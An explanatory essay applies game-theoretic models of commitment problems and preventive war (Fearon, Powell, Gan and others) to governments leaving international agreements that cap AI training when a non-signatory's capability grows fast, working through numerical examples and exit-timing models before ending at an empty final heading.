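# Commitment Problems and Early Exit from Agreements When a Rival's Power Is Rising Fast

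## The problem: restrained parties facing a fast-growing outsider

A commitment problem arises when all sides prefer a deal to a conflict, but the deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nobody can stop it from doing so. Political scientists developed the idea to explain war, especially wars that a state starts because it expects a rival to overtake it. The same reasoning may apply to agreements to limit artificial intelligence. A government or company that has accepted such limits may see an outsider pulling ahead, conclude that its own position will only get worse, and drop the limits while it can still compete.

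Suppose two states agree to cap the computing power that anyone on their territory may use to train an AI system. A third state, which has the chips and engineers to exceed the cap, does not sign. After a year, its best systems are slightly ahead of the signatories'. Both signatories expect the lead to widen every year, because the third state trains without a limit and uses its AI to build better AI. Neither signatory has been harmed so far, but each can imagine a time, perhaps a few years off, when the third state dictates the terms of trade, reads their secret communications and has little to fear from their armed forces. Each has to decide now whether to stay in the agreement.

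The two signatories are *restrained parties*, meaning they have accepted limits on what they build or do. The third state is a *holdout*, an actor that could do what the agreement limits but has not accepted those limits. Companies can play either role, and foreign observers may see little difference between a company and its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

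No agreement like the one in this case exists, and the United States and China have so far agreed on much less. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would begin talks on AI by November. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, after a meeting in Shenzhen, the two presidents also agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military AI decisions, though neither government explained how this would work. Neither step limits what either country may build.

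In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that China and the NATO members sign an agreement to cap training compute, while some states with less but still meaningful AI capability stay out. One of these holdouts then acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building the facilities, which would put it roughly level with the leading signatories. Finke treats this as the representative case for a signatory using a withdrawal clause, and recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken.

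The clause would matter, because general treaty law gives states only a limited right to leave. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Finke thinks that a non-signatory with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories would likely count as such a change. That may be true if the non-signatory's rise was a surprise, but signatories who foresaw it when they signed would find it much harder to meet the first condition.

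### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

Clashing interests explain why the two signatories and the holdout would have a dispute, but not why they would choose a wasteful way of settling it over a less wasteful one. Fearon (1995) made this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* with a small example. Two people bargain over $100. They can agree on a split, or either can start a fight, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

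The fight would cost the two sides $40 in total. This is the *bargaining surplus*, the amount they would together save by settling, and it does not depend on their being equally strong. If one of them had an 80% chance of winning, that person would insist on at least $60, but there would still be $40 to divide. So saying that a state went to war because it expected to gain explains little. Fearon objected that the usual accounts of war explained why fighting might look attractive, but not why the two sides missed a settlement that both would have preferred.

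The same puzzle arises with AI. If the agreement collapses and all three states race, the race costs them money and exposes them to danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using computer hardware to verify AI agreements, lists catastrophic misuse, war between great powers and loss of control over AI systems among the dangers of an uncoordinated race, all of which would severely harm both sides. The holdout would face these dangers too, so it should be willing to give something up to avoid them. For example, it could slow down or share what its systems produce in exchange for trade or a promise that nobody will attack its data centers. Why might the three states fail to reach such a bargain?

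Fearon found two answers persuasive. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them. The second is the commitment problem, which can undo a deal even when both sides have full information. Courts and police enforce contracts within a country, but no comparable authority enforces agreements between governments. Many agreements still last as long as no party gains by breaking them. The problem arises when one side can foresee that the other will gain by breaking the terms later.

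A *power shift*, meaning a change in what each side could obtain by force or competition if the deal collapsed, creates this prospect. The *declining side* is the actor whose relative power the parties expect to fall, and the *rising side* is the one whose relative power they expect to grow. A declining side can still grow stronger in absolute terms. In the opening case, the signatories' AI improves every year, but they are the declining side because the holdout's AI improves faster.

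### Acting because of later, acting because of now

*Preventive action* means acting now because the balance of power will probably be worse later. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy argues that the motive arises when leaders believe their military power is declining relative to a rising adversary's and fear what will follow. By Levy's account, the motive should be stronger the faster leaders expect to decline, the further behind they expect to end up, and the more likely they think a later war is.

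That fear may be of a bad peace rather than an attack. Fearon's declining state strikes because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq in control of much of the Gulf's oil would have had great bargaining leverage over a country that relied on that oil. The signatories in the AI case could reason the same way if they expected a series of worsening bargains, even without an invasion.

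*Preemptive action* means acting now because the other side seems about to act. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation between rivals, but they don't help the gunslingers because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. The danger comes from the advantage of moving first, and it exists even if neither gunslinger is growing stronger.

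*Early exit* is leaving or breaking an agreement because of an expected disadvantage, before the disadvantage has arrived. It includes both open withdrawal and secret cheating, but not leaving because the agreement has achieved its purpose. Early exit can be preventive, when a signatory leaves to start catching up with a growing holdout, or preemptive, when it leaves because it thinks its partner is about to quit.

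### Two promises that can fail

Suppose the holdout promises the signatories that however strong it becomes, it will not use its strength to extract concessions or threaten their survival. Even if the promise is sincere, the signatories know that the holdout will later be much stronger and would gain by breaking it. In Fearon's analysis, the distrust comes from this situation and does not require doubts about anyone's character, so the two sides can understand each other's motives perfectly and still be unable to make the deal hold.

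Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were the rising side, find the commitment problem particularly severe for AI. If powerful AI caused enormous economic growth, penalties that look heavy now might look trivial later, and a country could forfeit what is today a vast sum of money and barely notice. Reputation is also a doubtful safeguard, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the breach benefits their own country. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once dominance is within reach, so even a sincere promise from today's government is weak evidence of how the government that will hold the power would act.

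The signatories have their own credibility problem with the holdout. If they could bind themselves to resist its future demands, however much they lost by doing so, its growth would give it less leverage and they would have less reason to act early. But when the holdout makes those demands, the signatories will probably lose less by giving way than by fighting, and the holdout can foresee this too.

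The other promise is the one the restrained parties make to each other to stay in the agreement. It does not arise in Fearon's model of preventive war, which has only two states, one rising and one declining. In the AI case, it may be the first promise to break. Finke assumes, as the pessimistic case, that the signatories have no technical means of halting each other's AI development. Only minor material factors would then bind the great powers, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A signatory would weigh the damage to its reputation against what it could gain by moving first. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the side that defects first improves its odds of winning the race, but both sides lose the safety the agreement gave them.

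One departure can also set off others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives this as a reason for barriers to withdrawal. A state that leaves the treaty forgoes the right to AI infrastructure, and the remaining parties may take "Protective Actions" against it if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

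Each of the two failures makes the other worse. As the holdout grows, each signatory becomes more tempted to leave and knows that its partner does too. A signatory that would have waited may leave because it doubts that the other will wait. But fixing one promise does not fix the other. Signatories that bind themselves tightly to each other but have no hold over the outsider may only have committed themselves to decline.

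### Wait, leave or attack

A restrained party in this position has three options. It can wait, keeping to the limits and continuing to negotiate in the hope that the holdout joins, stumbles or behaves well. This preserves the benefits of restraint and the option to leave later, though by then leaving may be too late to matter. It can abandon the limits, by withdrawing openly or by cheating, and compete by training the larger systems that the agreement forbids. Or it can attack or sabotage the holdout's program, for example with cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses both methods and points to an obvious deterrent: China and the United States, the two countries at the forefront of AI, both have nuclear weapons.

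Scholars developed the theory of commitment problems to explain the third response. In Fearon's model, the declining state either accepts the rising state's demands or goes to war, and the winner of the war settles the dispute for good. Most work applying the theory to AI has kept that focus. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, could tempt states into preventive war. Leaving an agreement, unlike an attack, does nothing to the holdout's data centers and doesn't settle the dispute, so its benefit depends on whether the party that leaves can catch up. A theory of why states attack may therefore not explain why they leave agreements.

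### Why AI raises the question

States have long signed and left arms agreements as rivals rose and fell. AI makes the problem more pressing, partly because it may advance so fast. AI systems already do much of the work of building new AI systems, and Rendall and colleagues describe how this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation speeds up the development of the next. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. If those who expect rapid progress are even partly right, a holdout's small lead could become a large one in the time governments normally take to negotiate a treaty.

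The signatories would also have trouble measuring that lead. Planes and missiles can be counted, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what a system can do are imprecise even for people who have access to it. A satellite can photograph a data center but not the program running inside. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes a chapter on arms control by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could verify limits only by looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets. Few governments will agree to that, and a signatory that cannot see how far ahead the holdout is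 may well assume the worst.

Finally, some people expect the winner to stay ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes an all-out race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage", an extra benefit from reaching a capability before a rival does. At its extreme this would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all rivals and keep that position. A signatory that expects to fall behind for good, rather than for a few years, cannot plan to wait and recover later.

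Analysts seriously disagree about whether such an advantage is possible. Patell and Guest call it "not at all clear", since the leader would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level. Fearon, in a chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, doubts that AGI could give any state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defense against one. In another chapter, Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. Even if a disarming strike is technically unrealistic, fear that a rival will soon be able to launch one could be enough to provoke preventive action.

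## Bargaining models: why a large, fast shift in power can defeat a deal

If a rival's power grows slowly enough, the rival can offer the declining side enough to keep the peace, and both do better than they would by fighting. Fearon's model of preventive war shows how fast a shift in power must be to rule out such a deal. The model uses four quantities: a benefit to divide, each side's chance of winning a war, the cost of that war, and the weight both sides put on the future.

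### Fearon's model

Two states share a benefit, such as territory, trade or influence over other countries, worth 1 in every period, without end. At the start of each period, the rising side proposes a division. The declining side can accept, in which case both collect their shares and move on to the next period, or go to war, which settles the division for good. The rising side would win a war with probability p, and the declining side with probability 1 − p.

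Later payoffs count for less than present ones. The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff of 1 one period from now is worth today. If δ is 0.9, that payoff is worth 0.9 today, and a payoff of 1 two periods from now is worth 0.81. A benefit of 1 in every period, starting today, is worth a total of 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

Let war cost the declining side c per period. On average, fighting then brings it 1 − p − c per period, which adds up to

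(1 − p − c) / (1 − δ).

Now suppose that p rises from p₁ to p₂ after the first period and stays there, and that both sides know this in advance. The way to find out what the declining side will do is to start from the second period. By then the shift is over, and the rising side needs to offer only what war would yield, 1 − p₂ − c per period. It would gain nothing by offering more, and no earlier promise can force it to. In the first period it has every reason to be generous, because its rival is still strong. But it cannot hand over more than the whole of that period's benefit, which is 1. The best peace that the declining side can count on is therefore worth

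1 + δ(1 − p₂ − c) / (1 − δ).

The declining side attacks if war is worth more than this. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives the condition for war:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ).

Fearon writes the right-hand side as c_B(1 − δ)², where c_B is the cost of the war as a single sum. The two versions are equivalent because a single sum of c_B is worth c_B(1 − δ) per period.

### A worked example

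In a simple example, a declining side's chance of winning a war against its rising rival drops from 0.7 to 0.3 in one period. War reduces the declining side's payoff by 0.1 per period, and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the declining side fights at once, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per period, worth 6 in total. If it waits, it will get 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per period from the second period on, which will be worth 2 when it begins and is worth 1.8 today. Even if the rising side gave up the whole of the first period's benefit, peace would be worth only 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 to the declining side, less than half the value of war, so the declining side would still attack.

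War leaves both sides worse off than a lasting deal would. If war also lowers the rising side's payoff by 0.1 per period, that side can expect only 0.2 per period, worth 2. A permanent split of 0.65 for the declining side and 0.35 for the rising side would be worth 6.5 and 3.5 respectively. But the declining side can foresee that, once the shift has happened, the rising side could cut its rival's share from 0.65 to 0.2 without provoking a war.

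Solving the condition for p₂ − p₁ shows that a deal can survive a shift smaller than (1 − δ)(p₁ + c)/δ, which here is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.044.

| Fall in the declining side's chance of winning, in one period | Value of war now | Value of the best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 6 | 6.04 | Peace possible |
| 0.10 | 6 | 5.5 | War |
| 0.20 | 6 | 4.6 | War |
| 0.40 | 6 | 2.8 | War |

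Peace remains possible if the same total fall of 0.4 comes in ten steps of 0.04. To keep the peace in the first period, the rising side must give up 0.96 of the benefit. The required share drops by 0.04 in each later period, reaching 0.60 in the tenth, and once the shift is over the declining side accepts 0.2. The rising side can make each of these concessions.

The ten steps help because they take ten times as long, not because the two sides bargain ten times. Suppose a period is a year, and the whole fall of 0.4 happens within one year, but the two sides renegotiate ten times during it. Each round covers only about a tenth of the year's benefit, so the rising side has less to give away in each. The discount factor per round is about 0.99 and the threshold drops to about 0.004, but power falls by 0.04 per round, roughly ten times that. Signatories would therefore not solve the problem just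 by meeting a holdout every month instead of every year.

Patience lowers the threshold, because a declining side that cares more about the future gives more weight to what it will lose. With a discount factor of 0.96 per period instead of 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.017, and the ten steps of 0.04 would lead to war.

Doubling the declining side's cost of war to 0.2 per period raises the threshold only from 0.044 to 0.056. A higher cost makes fighting today less attractive, but it also lets the rising side offer less later. In the original example, with the fall of 0.4, the declining side would prefer to wait only if war cost it more than 0.6 per period, and it would then expect to lose most of the benefit just by fighting.

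A deal is limited by how much the rising side can hand over today. Powell's later review of this literature, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes this limit as a kind of "liquidity constraint". The rising side will have a lot of bargaining power later, but it can't use that power now. Powell lets the benefit vary from period to period and finds that war is more likely in bad times, when there is less to hand over. Anything that lets the rising side hand over more up front, such as loans or help from third parties, makes peace easier.

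### Powell's general condition

Fearon's threshold depends on who makes the offers. In his model, the rising side proposes every division, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war, and the declining side never gets more than it would from war. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found a condition that guarantees conflict under any bargaining rules.

It starts from what each side can secure for itself no matter what the other does. In these models that is usually the value of fighting. Call this amount R(t) for the rising side and D(t) for the declining side at time t, and let B be the value of the whole stream of benefits. A deal must fail if

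δR(t+1) − R(t) > B − [R(t) + D(t)].

The bargaining surplus is what the two sides would save by settling. A deal cannot survive if what the rising side can secure grows by more than this surplus in one period.

Rearranging gives D(t) + δR(t+1) > B. No peaceful path can satisfy both sides if the amount the declining side can claim by fighting today, plus the discounted amount the rising side can claim by fighting tomorrow, exceeds the total to be divided. In the worked example, with war costing each side 0.1 per period, the declining side's claim is 6 and the rising side's is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Together they come to 11.4, but the whole stream is worth only 10.

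Because this condition holds under any bargaining rules, it requires a larger shift in power. In the example, the declining side's chance of winning would have to fall by more than about 0.244 in one period, against 0.044 in Fearon's version. For falls between those two values, the outcome depends on who sets the terms. With a fall of 0.2, if the rising side makes the offers, waiting is worth 4.6 to the declining side, so it fights to get 6. If the declining side makes the offers, it keeps the surplus, so waiting is worth 6.4 and it stays at peace. A signatory to an AI agreement could therefore tolerate a much faster rise in a rival's power if it expected to keep some say over the terms, for example because the holdout still needed something that only the signatories could supply.

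The condition also explains why the threat of future punishment, which often sustains cooperation between rivals, may not be enough here. Powell shows that the condition can never hold in a game that repeats without changing, and that sufficiently patient players in such a game can always sustain some efficient deal. A power shift removes this protection because the game changes from one round to the next, and the rising side has less to fear from punishment each time the two sides meet.

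The argument applies to any action that hurts the side taking it but secures it a share of future benefits, whether or not that action is war. Powell finds the same logic in models of coups, secessionist civil wars and party politics. In party politics, a party that holds office but expects to lose it ties up its policies in rigid procedures, which hurt the party too but stop its opponents from undoing the policies. Powell sees the strongest statistical support for the mechanism in this case. Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh found that Democrats in American states were more likely to pass laws constraining government agencies when they thought their control was temporary. Powell warns that this evidence has limited relevance to places with weak institutions. In a legislature, a few seats can transfer most of the power overnight, but it is much less clear what would shift power so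 suddenly between governments.

### One mechanism behind three routes to war

Fearon had described three separate commitment problems: preventive war, war caused by the advantage of striking first, and war over territory that makes its owner stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell argues that all three come from a large, fast shift in power and differ in the source of that shift.

To compare them, suppose that fighting destroys a tenth of the benefit and that both sides are very patient, with a discount factor close to 1. In a preventive war, where the shift comes from growth, Powell's condition guarantees war if the rising side's chance of winning increases by more than about 0.11 in one period. This threshold is d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the benefit that fighting destroys.

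A first-strike advantage can produce a shift of the same size even when neither state is growing stronger. Suppose two evenly matched states would each win 56% of the time if they attacked first and 44% of the time if their rival did. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike, and its own chance of winning drops from 56% to 44% in the time it takes to make an offer. That gap of 0.12 is just over the threshold, so no peaceful division is safe from attack.

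Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often rules out every deal by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about this advantage, they didn't reason that one side would always want to attack. They had, after all, lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other problems harder to solve. This is consistent with Powell's unified account, since an advantage below the threshold leaves some deals possible.

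When states bargain over territory, the deal itself shifts power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant to give them up, partly because they believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A holdout that asked for advanced chips in exchange for a promise of restraint would raise a similar worry, because the chips would strengthen it in the next round of bargaining.

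Fearon found in a later model that concessions of this kind usually aren't dangerous. If each one shifts power only a little, the stronger state can keep gaining because its rival never finds any single concession worth fighting over. War breaks out only when a concession makes power jump, as handing over a mountain pass might. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump can cause war between very patient states. Powell attributes this to the assumption that war causes a fixed loss, which becomes almost negligible when the states compare it with an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a share of the benefits, the jump has to reach 0.11 to cause war, the same as in the other two cases.

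Powell applies similar reasoning to prizes that nobody can divide, which matters for AI if the winner of a race would take everything. Two sides could still draw lots for such a prize, with each side's chance of getting it equal to its chance of winning a war. Both would prefer this to fighting, because it gives them the same odds without the destruction. But the loser of the draw could refuse to honor the result.

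Commitment problems that share this mechanism may still need different remedies. Better defenses could remove a first-strike advantage without slowing a rival's growth, and redrawing a border to avoid a mountain pass would affect neither. Powell also describes a commitment problem that can arise without any shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that fighting once would be cheaper than paying for deterrence indefinitely. President Eisenhower raised this concern in a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. He thought the United States could probably deter the Soviet Union, but that if the expense went on indefinitely, the country might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

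### Slow shifts that last

If only large, sudden shifts in power are dangerous, most rivals have little reason to worry. Powell, citing earlier work, suggests that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though it is hard to say what numbers would be realistic in such simple models.

Colin Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, found that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist. A variant of the earlier example shows how. The declining side's chance of winning again falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in ten steps of 0.04, and fighting destroys a tenth of the benefit, but the discount factor is now 0.99. The whole stream of benefits is worth 100.

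No peaceful division can satisfy both sides over the full ten periods, even though Powell's one-period test indicates no problem. The amount the rising side can secure grows by about 3.3 in the first period, well below the bargaining surplus of 10, and its growth stays well below the surplus in every later period. But the declining side can fight now and expect 63. The rising side can take nothing for ten periods and then fight with a 0.7 chance of winning, which will be worth 63 then and is worth about 57 today. Together these claims come to 120, more than there is to divide.

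The difference arises because the one-period test counts only what the rising side could seize in the next period, as if its growth might stop there. When both sides know that the growth will continue, the rising side can do better by waiting. War is therefore certain when Powell's condition holds, but it can still occur when the condition fails.

This holds only if the states are patient, though. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the original example, a payoff ten periods away is worth only about a third as much as the same payoff today, and the two claims no longer exceed the total. Fearon's threshold gives the same results because it depends heavily on patience. Steps of 0.04 are below the threshold at a discount factor of 0.9 and above it at 0.99. Whether a shift counts as "large and rapid" therefore depends on how far ahead a state looks. A shift that takes decades might be slow for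 a politician facing an election next year, but fast for a government that thinks about its country's survival over a century. For the same reason, a holdout whose AI lead grows modestly but steadily could be as hard to tolerate as one that leaps ahead, provided that the signatories look far enough into the future.

### How does the fighting end?

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the basic model explains how wars start but not how they end. If two states fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal, then a later deal should be no more trustworthy, unless one of them has ceased to exist. Yet both states survive most wars, and 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. If states can make peace while the commitment problem remains, it is hard to see how that problem could have caused the war.

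This difficulty does not appear in Fearon's model because it treats war as a single event that settles everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev instead model war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. Either side can break a settlement with a surprise attack, and a side that attacks while the other holds back cannot lose that battle. To deter such an attack, each side must threaten a long and costly war in response. But both would rather make peace as soon as they can, so the threat is not believable.

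They argue that fighting solves the problem by destroying what there is to fight over. As resources shrink, a successful surprise attack wins less, so a weaker threat is enough to deter it. In their numerical example, two equal sides start with 30 units of resources each and dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle destroys 1 unit of each side's resources and has an 18% chance of eliminating one of them. If both survive twelve battles, they settle. By then they have destroyed 24 units, twice the value of the prize. The 48 units left, including the prize, are fewer than the 60 they would have kept if both had given up the prize.

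This shows that a commitment problem can produce a war that ends in a settlement, even when both sides are rational and well informed, but not that such endings are common. With an 18% chance of collapse in every battle, only about 9% of the wars in the example would reach the settlement, and the rest would end with the defeat of one side. In the historical data, nearly two-thirds of wars ended short of total victory.

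The answer may also fit some kinds of shift better than others. Leventoğlu and Slantchev model first-strike advantages and argue that their results extend to growth because the mechanism is the same. But battles that use up a rival's resources may leave the source of its growth intact, such as a larger population or better technology. If the war ended with that source still in place, the declining side would face the same prospect as before. The objection is even stronger against theories of early exit, since leaving an agreement need not destroy anything.

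### What the models assume

All of these results rest on simplifications, some of which matter a good deal for agreements on AI. One is that each state is usually a single actor with a single set of goals. Powell relaxes this in one model by splitting a state into two factions. The faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would improve its chances of staying in office. The other faction would like to prevent this by promising to share power or wealth afterwards, but it cannot commit to doing so. A government might therefore give up a good agreement, or keep a bad one, for reasons that have little to do with its rival.

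The two sides also know everything relevant, including each other's strength, the damage a war would do and the timing of the shift. Powell deliberately leaves out uncertainty. In the standard models that rely on it, war happens because one side misjudges what the other would accept, and a side that knew its rival's minimum demand would always prefer to meet it. Powell thinks this gets Britain's position in 1939 wrong, because growing certainty about Hitler's aims made Britain less willing to give way. But uncertainty is much of what makes real crises dangerous. Fearon suspects that preventive fears usually work together with hidden information, as in 1914, when these fears made German leaders more willing to risk a war they still hoped to avoid. Signatories who cannot measure a holdout's lead would face a similar mix of fear and uncertainty, and might act because they expect a shift that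 never comes.

The whole argument depends on the assumption that no outside enforcer exists, and a treaty with inspections and penalties would be an attempt to change that. The existing models also usually leave out third states. Powell calls this a limitation, because a third party that switches sides could shift power very quickly. If one restrained party left an agreement, the others could face the same kind of shift.

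Finally, neither side in this model can control the shift in power. In other models, the rising side chooses how fast to grow, so it has a reason to hold back if growing too fast would provoke an attack. Powell points out that a declining state can usually offset part of the shift by moving resources from civilian uses into arms. He considers this one reason to doubt that shifts as large as the condition requires are common, and calls the importance of shifting power as a cause of conflict "an open question".

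This omission is especially serious for a restrained party, because a party that leaves an AI agreement starts growing again and so changes the size of the power shift it feared.

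## Timing models: when leaving an agreement early beats waiting

A declining side that attacks can lock in its current odds of winning or halt its rival's growth, at least for a while, but a party that leaves an agreement gains only the freedom to compete. Leaving may even make matters worse, because the holdout may speed up when it sees a new rival start racing, and the other signatories may quit too.

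Leaving an agreement harms a state far less than fighting a war, and a state that leaves can come back, so a government might leave over a threat that it would never fight about. But this doesn't explain why it would leave early. If a signatory could leave next year and catch up just as well, it would only lose a year of the agreement's benefits by leaving now. Leaving early makes sense only if the state couldn't later recover the lead it would lose by staying.

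### The last safe exit

The following example uses invented numbers, not estimates of any real lead in AI, to show how such a deadline works. Suppose the signatories and the holdout start level, and the holdout gains g months of lead for every year that the limits hold. A lead of more than K months can never be closed. A signatory that leaves needs L years to buy chips, build data centers and hire researchers before the holdout's lead stops growing. L is the signatory's *response lag*, the time between a rival's move and when its own response takes effect.

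If the signatory leaves after t years, the gap will reach g(t + L) months before it stops growing. That stays within K only if

t ≤ K/g − L.

With K at 12 months, the last safe exit depends on the other two numbers as follows.

| Holdout's gain per year | Response lag | Last safe exit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 8 months | 1 year | 6 months |
| 8 months | 3 months | 1 year and 3 months |

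Doubling the holdout's speed cuts the time available by three quarters, because the lag is a year in both cases. If the holdout gained 12 months a year with the same lag, the signatory would have to leave on the day the agreement started.

A signatory with a shorter lag can wait longer before leaving. It could shorten its lag by keeping chips, power supplies and research teams on standby. But its partners could take this for preparation to cheat, and if they were right, they would have less warning.

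The formula also assumes that the holdout doesn't react. If, in the first case, it responded to the exit by gaining 8 months instead of 4 during the year of lag, the last safe exit would move from two years to one. If the signatory could only slow the growth of the gap, leaving would postpone the loss but not prevent it, so no exit would be safe.

A signatory that knew all these numbers would stay until the last safe date and then leave. An earlier exit needs another explanation, such as doubt about the numbers or fear that a partner will leave first.

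### Less time to respond, even when everyone complies

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) contains the closest formal counterpart to this illustration, a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. The model's inputs are assumptions, several of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts.

Gan first models a leader that pauses alone while the follower races, like a restrained party that is still ahead of a holdout. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. A restrained leader may therefore have more time than its lead suggests. But if the follower relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in about six months.

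The leader can also slow down without stopping. In the same scenario, it stays ahead until it finishes even if it puts only 0.85% of its computing power into making its systems more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. So a restrained party might have a middle option between honoring the limits in full and abandoning them. But with both countries' programs still running, the chance of catastrophe in the scenario is still 72%, compared with 80% if both race at full speed.

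Gan then models a pause by both countries and finds that the time to respond still shrinks. The gap in capability stays fixed, but both sides keep accumulating chips, and total computing power doubles every six months. A secret program launched later in the pause can therefore use more computing power. The time the follower would need to catch the paused leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Only the capacity for a sudden breakout grows, so this power shift, unlike those in Powell's models, doesn't show up in the visible gap.

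To find out when the agreement fails, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if both race. If the other side catches the cheating in time, both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time to respond shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% takes more intensive monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

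In the main example, those limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months. If restarting takes the leader two months, they meet earlier, in month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The prospects are also worse for near equals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the baseline cost.

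These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on what counts as winning. In the model, the follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. But even if the leader waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts, in month 39.6. If only that final milestone mattered, breaking out would give the follower no decisive advantage.

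The agreement also depends on the leader's threat to restart, which may not be believable. Gan uses the scenario's estimates of catastrophe and finds that a race at the start of the pause would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement is then workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

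### Known end dates and the threat of retaliation

A fixed end date gives signatories a different reason to leave early. Suppose two of them agree to hold back for ten years. In each year, both get 3 if they comply and 1 if they cheat by racing. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the tenth year, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Both can foresee this in the ninth year, so they have no reason to comply then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. By this reasoning, called *backward induction*, cheating in every round is the only equilibrium when players repeat this kind of dilemma a known number of times, though people in laboratory experiments often cooperate for some of the rounds.

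Without a known end date, the signatories can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. A signatory that cheats gains 1 that year, but if the other responds by racing from then on, the cheater loses 2 in every later year. A signatory therefore gains nothing overall by cheating as long as its discount factor is at least one third. Game theorists call the general version of this result, for sufficiently patient players, the "folk theorem".

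A slow response weakens the threat. If the other signatory takes k years to notice and react, the cheat gains 1 in each of those years before its losses begin. The agreement then survives only if the discount factor raised to the power k is at least one third. With a discount factor of 0.7, it can survive a lag of three years but not four.

The threatened response must also hurt the cheat. A signatory that quits can lose its partners' restraint, but a holdout that never joined is already racing and doesn't benefit from an agreement it expects to collapse. If the agreement lasts, the holdout may benefit a great deal from its rivals' restraint. The signatories could then deter it by retaliating, but only if they made their restraint conditional on its behavior from the start.

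### Moving first to avoid moving second

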